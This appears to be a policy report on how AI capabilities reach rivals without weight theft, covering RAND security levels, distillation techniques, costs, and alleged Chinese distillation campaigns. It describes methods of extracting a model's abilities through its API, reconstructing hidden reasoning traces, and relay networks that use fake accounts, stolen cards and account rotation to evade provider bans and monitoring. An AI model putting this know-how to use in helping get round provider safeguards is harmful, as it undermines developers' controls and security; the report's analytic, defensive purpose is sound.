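# API distillation and researcher mobility as ways around the security of AI model weights

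## What does weight security protect, and what can leave without the weights?

API distillation and researcher mobility can both transfer an AI model's abilities to a competitor without anyone copying the model itself. In API distillation, a developer buys answers from a rival's model and trains its own model on them. In researcher mobility, people who helped build a leading model take what they learned to a new employer. Both routes figure in the American debate about China, whose developers compete with US firms while export controls keep them short of computing power, as the Washington think tank CNAS describes in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Much of the public work on securing AI models instead concerns theft of the file that holds a model's weights.

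### Weights and the API

A language model consists of an architecture, which specifies the calculations a computer performs and their order, and weights, which are the numbers used in those calculations. To set the weights, the developer trains the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch of errors. The developer then refines the model using worked solutions and rewards for solving problems. Running the finished model requires none of these training steps. A computer applies the calculations to the user's text to get a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one), picks a token, and repeats.

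A stolen copy of a model's weights works at once because the file contains the result of the training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND (2024), names only two things that a thief still needs, which are enough computing power to run the model and its architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights. The report puts the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words, and cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These prices are two years old, but the thief avoids the cost of training whatever it is.

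Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told a US Senate committee that the file for a leading model is probably several terabytes. Moving that much data out of a company takes effort, but Toner (2026) considers it possible. Anyone who succeeds can modify the model and build on it without a provider monitoring them.

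Most customers never have access to the weights. They use the model through a paid application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a query, and the provider runs the model on its own machines and returns an answer. The provider can log the query, refuse it or close the account. The customer can keep the answers, which may be explanations, code or assessments of other texts' quality, but cannot run the model on its own chips, alter the weights directly or continue using the model after the provider cuts off access.

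Every answer a model gives depends on its weights and so carries some information about them. RAND notes that researchers have used ordinary API access to recover the embedding matrices of several OpenAI models. These matrices are the part of the weights that links tokens to the numbers the model calculates with. It is unclear whether anyone could recover a whole frontier model (one at or near the best of its time) this way, and the experts Nevo's team consulted gave answers from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". Distillation avoids the need to recover the weights, because it trains a new model whose weights need not resemble the original's.

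### Four things a rival may want

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a companion to RAND's earlier study, stresses that anyone who holds a model's weight file can run the model, retrain it for new purposes and profit from it without further research. The file does not include instructions for building a successor, although a skilled person can learn something from it about how the developer made the model.

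A rival may settle for training its own model to behave similarly on similar tasks. It can do this through distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs or judgements of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the provider's terms or access rules, and Anthropic and OpenAI accuse named Chinese developers of this. Sources disagree about how much of the teacher's ability the student gains. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, claims in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that competitors can acquire powerful capabilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" of developing them independently. Toner more cautiously says that distillation can only form part of a larger training process, where it lets a developer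 speed up or skip some phases but does not supply a complete model.

A training recipe is valuable because it can produce more than one model. Toner uses the term algorithmic secrets for the privately held techniques that go into designing and training a model: its architecture, the sequence of training steps, practical know-how, and new research ideas. Many of them can be stated in a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call much the same thing "algorithmic insights" and sort them by whether they apply before and during the main training run, in the refinement afterwards, or in running the finished model efficiently and well. They exclude raw datasets from the category. To show the value of these methods, they cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is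 nearly a threefold reduction each year.

A recipe is of little use, however, without the resources to train a model with it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a case in which someone stole the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, before its inventors published it. The thief would not have had a usable model, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on. That would have been very valuable to a company with chips, data and engineers, and worth almost nothing to anyone else, except perhaps as something to sell.

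The people who can use the recipe have two kinds of knowledge. One is algorithmic secrets, which they could write down or tell someone. The other is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people acquire by doing the work and cannot fully put into words, such as a sense of which experiment deserves scarce computing time or what a strange dip in a training curve probably means. A company that hires an experienced researcher gets much of this tacit knowledge, along with whatever secrets the researcher remembers and is willing to use, while a hacker who copies a company's internal documents gets little of it. According to Toner, algorithmic secrets frequently move between companies, and between countries, with researchers who change jobs.

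### What the security levels cover

Here, weight security means the measures that keep outsiders and insiders from copying the weight files. RAND's 2024 study covered only theft, copying or mimicry of the weights. It excluded the confidentiality of architecture, training data and source code, as well as the misuse of legitimate APIs, partly because weights are easier to contain. A developer can gather them in a few guarded places and let staff work with them through software that makes copying hard. An architecture is harder to contain because it contains far less information, many employees need to know it, and it can leave "in the mind of an engineer".

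The RAND study's main tool is a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level describes the most capable attacker a developer's protection can probably withstand, and RAND roughly estimates the size of each kind of attack.

| Level | Attacks the system can probably stop | Upper size of such an attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professional hackers | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
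| SL3 | Operations by crime syndicates and industrial spies, and theft by insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

If the attacker is China, the bottom two rows are the relevant ones, and the top two are too weak to matter much. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first draft of requirements for that level. Developers do not publish which level they have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, one speaker guessed that most frontier developers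 had just about finished SL2 and were moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4.

The rules for storing weights get stricter at each security level. SL2 keeps the weights on servers and off laptops. SL3 reduces the number of people with access and makes them work through restricted interfaces. SL4 isolates the storage and adds hardware that caps how much data can flow out. SL5 keeps all weights, except those in production use, on a network with no outside connection. Output caps rely on the weight file being vastly larger than a single answer to a customer, so a cap can greatly slow theft while still letting answers through. Some of RAND's experts thought such caps very useful, while others thought they would fail or badly hamper legitimate work. But caps leave distillation and researcher mobility open, because the company has to release the answers it sells, and a secret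 that fits in one sentence is small enough to pass through any cap.

Weight security measures also give some protection against losses that don't involve stealing the weights. RAND's list of 38 attack methods includes "model extraction" and "model distillation", both of which work through queries. The SL3 benchmark calls for a limit on how many queries a customer can make with one set of credentials, and for monitoring to block malicious queries. It also includes a programme against insider threats. A developer that met all of SL3 would therefore be slightly better protected against distillation, and against employees who steal documents, than one that only secured its storage. None of these measures prevents an employee from resigning and using what they remember in a job elsewhere.

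Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a second scale for the recipe, with five "insight security levels" that build on the weight levels and use the same five classes of attacker. They count 44 methods of attack, six of them specific to insights, including risks from former employees and attackers coaxing information out of staff in conversation. The defences also differ in kind, and the central one is to divide knowledge into compartments so that few people hold all of it, which at the upper levels means restricting travel, remote work and who may talk to whom. They suggest that a company could reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its insights if it thought the weights were the likelier target.

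The recipe for a model can be stolen without its weights, as happened at OpenAI in 2023. An attacker got into the company's internal communication channels and took information about how it develops its technology. Toner classes the incident as a loss of algorithmic secrets.

### The bypass argument

A sceptic may ask what guarding the weights achieves if so much can leave without them. The US–China gap here means the capability lag, measured as the number of months since the best US model performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. The sceptic's argument is as follows.

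1. Distillation transfers much of a US model's capability to Chinese developers.
2. People who change employers transfer much of the recipe.
3. Both transfers continue whatever US developers do to protect weight storage.
4. So hardening weight storage barely changes the US–China gap.
5. So the money for hardening belongs elsewhere.

Several writers have each made part of this argument. CNAS supports premises 1 and 3. It argues that distillation lets Chinese developers make faster and larger gains than they could alone, and that it circumvents the defences around the weights because it requires no access to them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early version of premise 2 in *Lock down the labs*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought leaked algorithmic secrets were the most likely way for China to stay competitive, and that they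 were worth as much to it as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. He warned that a Chinese company could pay $100 million to hire away anyone who knew them.

Aschenbrenner did not go on to premises 4 and 5. He wanted the secrets protected first because developers were already working out the decisive ones, whereas a stolen GPT-4 would have done China little good. But he thought the weights would matter enormously once models could automate AI research, and that protecting them would take years of preparation. Toner also reports that weights are widely considered a frontier developer's highest-priority intellectual property.

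Premises 1 and 2 are empirical, and what they imply depends mostly on how large "much" is. A transfer that saves a Chinese developer two weeks would be real, but it would support a very different conclusion from one that saves a year. Premise 3 is partly a matter of definition, since securing a storage server does not affect answers already sold or what a researcher remembers. It is partly empirical because it depends on whether a wider security programme, of the kind RAND describes at SL3 and above, also catches some distillers and disloyal staff.

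Premise 4 does not follow from the first three. Those premises describe what China gets without stealing weights, while premise 4 compares the situations with and without hardened storage, so it also depends on what theft would add. Let G be the lead, in months, that remains with distillation and hiring, and let T be the lead that would remain after a successful theft. If hardening lowers the chance of a theft from p to q, it preserves (p − q) × (G − T) months of lead on average.

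In an invented example, distillation and hiring have together cut a twelve-month lead to six months, and hardening would lower the chance of theft from 50 to 10 per cent. If a theft would cut the remaining lead to one month, hardening preserves two months on average, a third of what is left. If a theft would cut it only to five months, hardening preserves less than two weeks. Premises 1 to 3 are equally true in both cases. To reach premise 4, the sceptic has to add either that stolen weights would give Chinese developers little beyond what they already get from model answers and hired researchers, or that hardening would hardly change the chance of theft, whether because nobody is about to steal the weights or because a determined state would get them anyway.

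Premise 5 moves from a claim about effects to one about spending, which requires that some other use of the money would do more good and that the main reason to spend it is the gap with China. RAND's case for weight security was broader, because its scale of attackers begins with amateurs and includes criminals and terrorist groups. A stolen model could be dangerous in their hands whichever country was ahead.

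## How does distillation through an API work?

Distillation began as a way for companies to shrink their own models. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) described a method for doing this at Google, where the most accurate systems often averaged the predictions of several networks and needed too much computation to serve large numbers of users. The method, which built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and colleagues, trains one small network to reproduce the large system's output probabilities. An API customer normally never sees those probabilities. Customers who distil a rival's model use a cruder version that works from text alone.

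### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A neural network that chooses among several outputs first computes a score, or logit, for each one. In an image classifier the outputs are labels, and in a language model they are tokens. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of output i, the sum runs over all the outputs, and τ is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. If three tokens have logits of 10, 6 and 2, their probabilities are 98.2, 1.8 and 0.03 per cent at a temperature of 1, and 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 per cent at a temperature of 4.

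The probabilities of wrong answers are useful because they show how the teacher generalises. In the example that Hinton and colleagues give, a good classifier is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but still far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. A label that just reads "BMW" contains none of this. At a temperature of 1, however, the small probabilities are so close to zero that they hardly affect training. So Hinton and colleagues raise the temperature of both networks and train the student to minimise the cross-entropy between them:

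L_soft = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

The teacher's probabilities are p and the student's are q. The loss is lowest when the two sets are equal, and each training step adjusts the student's weights to bring them closer. If the developer also knows the correct answers, it can add the ordinary loss for getting the label right, L_label, computed at a temperature of 1 and with a small weight λ:

L = τ² × L_soft + λ × L_label

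Raising the temperature scales the soft term's effect on the weights by roughly 1/τ², and the factor τ² restores the balance. At very high temperatures, minimising L_soft amounts to matching the student's logits to the teacher's, apart from a constant. Once trained, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

Hinton and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained on the correct labels alone made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected a single number in the network that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It could do this because the large network's probabilities for images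 of other digits indicated which of them looked a bit like a 3.

Customers cannot use this method through an API that returns only text, because computing L_soft requires the probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which may run to 100,000 tokens or more. Many APIs let customers set a temperature, but that only changes how the provider picks each token. Some have also returned probabilities, but only for a handful of the most likely tokens. Even a full set would be awkward to use if the two models split text into tokens differently, because their vocabularies would not line up.

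### Training on the teacher's text

The usual substitute is to treat the teacher's reply as if it were the correct answer. For a prompt x and a reply made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss is:

L_text = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The student takes the prompt and the reply up to some point and assigns a probability to the token that actually came next. The lower that probability, the higher the loss. Developers use the same loss to train language models on any other document, and they call the procedure supervised fine-tuning when the documents are prompts paired with good replies. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) also use this loss to train their students in *The Distillation Game*.

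If the provider picks tokens according to the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 1, the average of L_text over many replies equals L_soft at that temperature. Both losses therefore push the student towards the same probabilities, but the text gives a much noisier signal. In the example above, the second token has a probability of 1.8 per cent, so a customer would need about 55 replies from the same starting point to see it once. With L_soft, the student would get that probability the first time. A distiller who has only text can make up some of the difference by buying more text.

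The distiller can also discard replies that fail a test or reach a wrong answer, and weight the rest by how useful they are. Allouah and colleagues estimate an example's usefulness by checking whether a training step on it would also reduce the student's errors on the distiller's target task. On two sets of maths problems, this reweighting raised the students' accuracy by roughly 50 per cent over training on all examples equally, even though the teacher's text had been altered to hinder distillation.

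### What a distiller asks the teacher for

The simplest form of API distillation trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, called the teacher. The distiller collects prompts in the areas where its model is weak, sends them to the teacher, filters the replies and trains on what is left. This works well when the answer itself shows the skill, as in translation or a short piece of code, but less well when the answer is only the final result of a long calculation.

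Allouah and colleagues include a school math problem about a man who drives 37,000 miles every four months for nine years. A student model trained only on the answer, 999,000, has to infer the steps that led to it. A reasoning trace includes those steps: a year has three four-month periods, so he drives 111,000 miles a year and 999,000 miles in nine years. Each step is easy to predict from the one before, and the student can reuse the steps on other problems. Traces for harder problems also include false starts and corrections, which a polished answer usually leaves out.

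Most US providers now hide these traces or show only a summary, so distillers look for substitutes. They can ask the teacher to explain its answer in full, although the explanation may differ from the hidden trace. They can also train a separate model to expand summaries and answers into detailed reasoning, which Allouah and colleagues call trace inversion. The distiller then trains its student on the reconstructed traces, which must be good enough to learn from but need not closely match the originals.

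Tool-use records are harder for a provider to hide. When a model works as an agent, it writes a command, the customer's software runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. The software has to receive every command to run it, so the customer has a record of how the teacher searched a codebase, ran the tests and responded when they failed. The distiller trains the student to predict each of the teacher's commands from the results so far.

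The teacher can also grade the student's work. The distiller sends the teacher two of the student's attempts and asks which is better and why, or asks it to score an attempt against a list of criteria. A grade contains much less text than a worked solution, but it addresses mistakes the student actually makes. The distiller can use the grades directly as rewards, or train a separate grading model on them and stop paying for the API.

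Finally, the teacher can write exercises for the student. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, needs many tasks of the right difficulty, each with a way to check the result. A strong model can write a programming problem along with the tests that a correct solution must pass. The student may then learn a good deal from the exercise without training on any of the teacher's solutions.

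### Why the student still has to practise

Purchased answers can replace human-written examples, but they cannot replace the student's own attempts in reinforcement learning. In that kind of training, the student tries each task several times, a program or grader scores the attempts, and training makes the tokens in the better ones more likely. A simple form of the loss for an attempt y is −A × log q(y), where q(y) is the student's probability of producing y and A measures how much better y did than expected. This loss is used to estimate how changing the student's probabilities would change its success rate, so the attempts have to come from the current student or a recent version of it, which developers call on-policy training.

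Practice also covers situations that the teacher's text leaves out. Expert solutions show a student what to do after an expert's first five steps, but a student working alone may make a mistake at the second step and reach a situation that none of those solutions contain. When it practises, its own attempts lead it into such situations, and the rewards favour attempts that recover.

The student's owner has to pay for this practice. The owner needs chips to generate the attempts, which may each be tens of thousands of tokens long, and more computers to run the code or websites that the student works with. As the student improves, its old attempts go out of date, so the owner has to generate new ones. These costs come on top of the API bill, which fits Toner's view that distillation is only one part of training.

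Distillation can still make the practice more productive, because a student that never solves a task gets no reward to learn from. The Decoder's *AI study reveals key factors behind LLM's long-term reasoning abilities* describes experiments by IN.AI, Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon University on two small models. The researchers found that fine-tuning on examples before reinforcement learning was not essential, but that fine-tuning on long reasoning traces gave better results than using short ones and made the later reinforcement learning more effective.

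A developer with full access to the teacher can combine the two approaches. Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, a post for the US company Thinking Machines Lab, describes having the student write its own attempts while the teacher scores them token by token. The loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities depart from the teacher's on text that the student wrote. In effect, each token y gets its own score:

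A = log p(y) − log q(y)

The score is positive when the teacher gives the student's token a higher probability than the student did, and negative when it gives a lower one. Ordinary reinforcement learning may give one score for an entire attempt, so scoring each token provides much more information, which Lu argues makes training far more efficient. But this requires the teacher's probability for every token the student writes, which a text-only API does not return.

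Researchers have recently looked for ways to get a similar effect from text. One approach rewards the student when its actions mean the same as the teacher's. Another has the teacher finish an attempt that the student began, and a third derives marking criteria from differences between the two models' work. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Communicative On-Policy Distillation*, instead let the student ask the teacher for help. Their method has four steps:

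1. While working on a task, the student can either act or send the teacher a question in its own words.
2. If the student asked for help and the task succeeded, the developer keeps the full record.
3. The student tries the same task again without help.
4. The student's weights score each token of the new attempt twice, once with the successful record in view and once without. Training makes a token more likely if seeing the record raised its probability.

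The student thus acts as its own token-by-token teacher, and the outside model only has to answer questions. Luo and colleagues trained a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) for 6,400 episodes, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the teacher. They then had the student work without help on 640 test tasks, including shopping, coding and automated research. Its average score rose from 45.3 to 59.8, while the teacher scored 80.7. The best of five earlier text-only methods reached 51.2.

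However, a comparison model that had practised for task rewards without a teacher scored 54.2. Practice alone could therefore account for about nine of the 14.5 points, and it outscored all five earlier methods. The result comes from very small students on a test that resembles their training, so it is weak evidence about frontier models. It does show that hiding the teacher's probabilities no longer prevents a distiller from using the teacher during the student's own practice. The distiller still has to supply the practice, and must now keep querying the API throughout.

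### What DeepSeek's R1 passed on to smaller models

The best-known measurements of what a student model gains come from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that distilled its own reasoning model. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems with traces, which DeepSeek had filtered for correct answers, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and answering factual questions. DeepSeek used only supervised fine-tuning on the students, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

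The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on a single attempt, averaged over several tries. AIME 2024 is a difficult American school mathematics competition, MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
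| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher), 671 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

The 32-billion-parameter student scored within about seven points of its teacher on AIME with a twentieth of the parameters. DeepSeek also trained the same Qwen model without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored 25.6 points lower than the distilled version. For a small model, training on a strong reasoner's traces worked much better than reinforcement learning alone. Size also mattered, since the smallest student trained on the same examples solved less than half as many AIME problems as the largest.

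These results are probably near the best a distiller can expect. DeepSeek owned the teacher, so it had the complete traces and could generate as many as it liked. The Qwen models were already good at mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The 32-billion-parameter student lagged further on GPQA, possibly because science questions depend more on facts that a model learns in its main training run. All the students also started well below their teacher. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the existing frontier might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

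### How much do the exact traces add?

If most of what students gained from R1 came from the exact wording of its reasoning traces, US providers could stop much of the transfer by hiding their own models' traces. But Allouah and colleagues found that students trained on summaries and answers from commercial frontier models still gained a nontrivial amount of capability, even without reweighting the examples. The remaining question is how much more they would gain from the full traces.

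OpenAI described an internal study of this for cyber skills in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a post of 20 November 2026. Every training run started from the same pretrained student. Some students trained on the teacher's final responses, summaries of its reasoning and its interactions with tools, which a customer can normally see. Others also got its exact reasoning traces. The training material came from programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks, according to a Spanish press report, OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

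After supervised fine-tuning, the students trained on exact traces generally did better, but much of their advantage disappeared when OpenAI trained the students further with reinforcement learning. OKDIARIO reports that the exact-trace student then stayed ahead only at the largest compute budget tested, and that the student trained on visible outputs did better at smaller budgets. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* specifies that this is the inference budget, the amount of computation a trained student may use on a task. But it mentions only that the advantage persisted at higher budgets, which makes the case for hiding traces look stronger than it is.

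OpenAI still concludes that protecting the traces can limit the transfer of cyber capabilities. That is a fair reading if the main worry is the hardest tasks, since people are likely to pay for a large inference budget on those. A student trained on complete traces may have learned to make better use of long reasoning, though this explanation is a guess. For tasks with a modest budget, the study suggests that a distiller willing to do reinforcement learning loses little or nothing by working from summaries, even though OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that hidden traces matter.

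Independent researchers have reached a similar result for reasoning more generally. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when students then went through reinforcement learning, data that is easy to get from current APIs improved them as much as the full hidden traces did. This makes sense if the purchased text mainly gives the student a good enough start to keep improving through reinforcement learning. The result also means that tests that stop after supervised fine-tuning tend to overstate what a provider gains by hiding traces. However, the distiller needs enough computing power for the reinforcement learning.

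### A worked example of volume and cost

A large distillation campaign might involve 13 million exchanges, the number that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese developer MiniMax. If each exchange used between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens of input and output, the total would be between 130 billion and 325 billion tokens. This assumes long coding and agent tasks; ordinary chat would use far fewer tokens.

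Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 at a list price of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. If every token were billed at the output price, the campaign would cost between $3.3 million and $8.1 million. This is an upper limit at these list prices, because input is cheaper and makes up most of the tokens in agent tasks. Even the higher figure is about a tenth of the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4.

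The R1 distillation needed much less text. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged a little over 5,000 tokens each, or roughly 4 billion in total, which would cost about $100,000 at the Opus output price. The imagined campaign appears to have collected 33 to 81 times as much text.

But most of that difference could be repetition. An agent's software usually sends the whole history of a task back to the model at every step. In a task of 20 steps that each add 1,000 tokens, the first exchange processes 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the last 20,000. The total is 210,000 tokens, but the finished record contains only 20,000. The average exchange uses 10,500 tokens, close to the lower assumption above. At 20 exchanges per task, 13 million exchanges make up 650,000 tasks and about 13 billion tokens of distinct text, roughly three times the R1 set. If the model wrote all the new text, the bill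 would be about $0.9 million, and less with the discounts providers give for repeated input.

Some of those 13 billion tokens would be useless for training. The distiller would discard failed tasks and pay for hidden reasoning it never received. It might also spend part of its budget on grading or exercises, which produce little text for the student to copy. Token counts are therefore a poor measure of how much capability a campaign transferred, and estimating how many months of the US–China gap those gains represent requires other evidence.

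Training on the purchased text is cheap as well. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A student model with 32 billion parameters, trained on 4 billion tokens, would need about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 530 hours, so 100 of them could make one pass through the data in under six hours. The distiller's larger expenses are the base model it starts from and the reinforcement learning that follows.

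## What is known about Chinese developers distilling US models?

Chinese developers have trained models on the outputs of US models, and some of their researchers have published papers explaining how. Allegations of large covert campaigns are harder to assess. Most come from US companies that hold the relevant logs but compete with the firms they accuse, and nobody outside those companies has verified their figures. The logs also record only what a customer asked and received, not what the customer later used for training.

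### How transfer stations get around regional bans

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. People in China buy access anyway on a grey market, whose customers include students, professors, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies, as Uren explains in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026). The central businesses in this market are transfer stations, relays that resell access to US models and hide who is asking. A query typically travels as follows:

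1. The operator of the transfer station collects accounts in bulk, using foreign phone numbers and, where a provider checks identity, fake documents. Some agents travel to low-income countries to recruit real people who can pass the checks.
2. A customer pays the operator through a Chinese payment service and sends a query to the operator's server.
3. The operator's software picks one of the accounts and forwards the query from a server outside mainland China, often in Hong Kong or Singapore.
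4. The US provider sees a foreign account at a foreign address, runs the model and returns the answer, which the operator passes on. If the provider bans the account, the software moves to another.

Setting up a relay takes little skill. CNAS describes two open-source Chinese packages, One-API and New-API, that manage accounts and billing. It also found storefronts on the shopping platforms Taobao and Xianyu, where the top reseller of Claude access had completed over 50,000 transactions. One large operator, CloseAI, lists bans among its ordinary operating expenses and claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients.

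Prices can be 70 to 90 per cent below the official ones, according to Uren. Operators save money by collecting free sign-up credits, splitting one subscription among several customers, or secretly answering with a cheaper model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes some also using stolen credit cards and API keys. Operators earn more by selling logs of their customers' queries and answers to model developers, so a developer can train on Claude's answers without sending Claude a query.

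Anthropic accuses the Chinese company SenseTime of buying such transcripts from data vendors. It also says that MiniMax used a shell company to run its own relay, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted the logs for training, which is plausible, although reselling access can be profitable in itself.

Relays make it hard to tell who is distilling. In February, Anthropic reported that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillers' queries with those of unrelated customers. Using a relay does not prove that a customer is distilling, as the US think tank SCSP notes in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026). A relay cannot hide the prompts, so the company that runs the model can still look for patterns in them. But that company may be a cloud provider rather than the developer. CNAS points out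 that Amazon Web Services promises not to share customers' inputs and outputs with the developers whose models it hosts.

### OpenAI's case against DeepSeek

Soon after R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without authorisation, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but neither he nor the companies made that evidence public. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, goes further than the Bloomberg report, stating that both companies claimed DeepSeek had partly trained R1 on ChatGPT.

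A team led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested models for signs of a foreign origin, using prompts designed to get past what developers had taught the models about their identity. Alibaba's Qwen-Max answered that it was Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 answered that OpenAI had created it, as Cheung reports in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026).

Such answers are suggestive, but a model could also have learned them by accident, because the public web contains a great deal of text written by US chatbots. DeepSeek gave this explanation when its R1 paper appeared in the journal *Nature* in September 2025. It denied deliberately adding OpenAI's outputs to its base model's training data, but acknowledged that the web pages it collected included many answers from OpenAI's models. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute testified to Congress in April 2026 that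 a DeepSeek paper described using external data to improve R1, but this is little evidence of distillation because external data can come from many places.

OpenAI gave more detail in a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026. The memo said an internal review had found that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from. It also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from US models automatically. Bloomberg read the memo, but the findings are OpenAI's own. Engineers in a banned region might disguise and automate ordinary work in the same way, so the memo is stronger evidence of unauthorised access than of training on the outputs.

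### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic has published the most detailed numbers. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) of conducting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a June letter to US lawmakers, which Uren summarises, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of conducting another 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts. In September it published much higher counts and added SenseTime, Xiaomi and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) to the companies it accused. All exchange counts in the table are minimums.

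| Developer | Anthropic's disclosure | Period covered | Exchanges | Reported targets or methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Not stated | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive queries |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | Not stated | 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Not stated | 13 million | Coding and tool use |
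| Alibaba | June 2026 | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Software engineering and long tasks |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | May to July | 151 million | Written-out reasoning, mainly for coding and agent tasks |
| Moonshot | September 2026 | May to July | 23 million | Relayed customer requests, hidden reasoning |
| DeepSeek | September 2026 | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | Relayed customer requests, hidden reasoning |
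| Zhipu | September 2026 | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | Cleaning reasoning traces, grading, cyber skills |
| Xiaomi | September 2026 | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | Replaying its own customers' sessions |

Anthropic linked the February accounts to companies by comparing network addresses, infrastructure and request metadata. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans. MiniMax also moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

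Several separate clues of this kind make a completely mistaken attribution seem unlikely. But Anthropic has not released the records, and SCSP describes the counts as provider-reported allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic also has a stake in the policy debate, since it argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting China's access to chips.

The February count for DeepSeek, 150,000 exchanges, is less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models. That might be enough to improve particular skills or build a grading model, but it is hardly enough to account for DeepSeek's progress as a whole. The September count is much higher, at 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days. At that rate, DeepSeek would have passed its February total in just over four hours.

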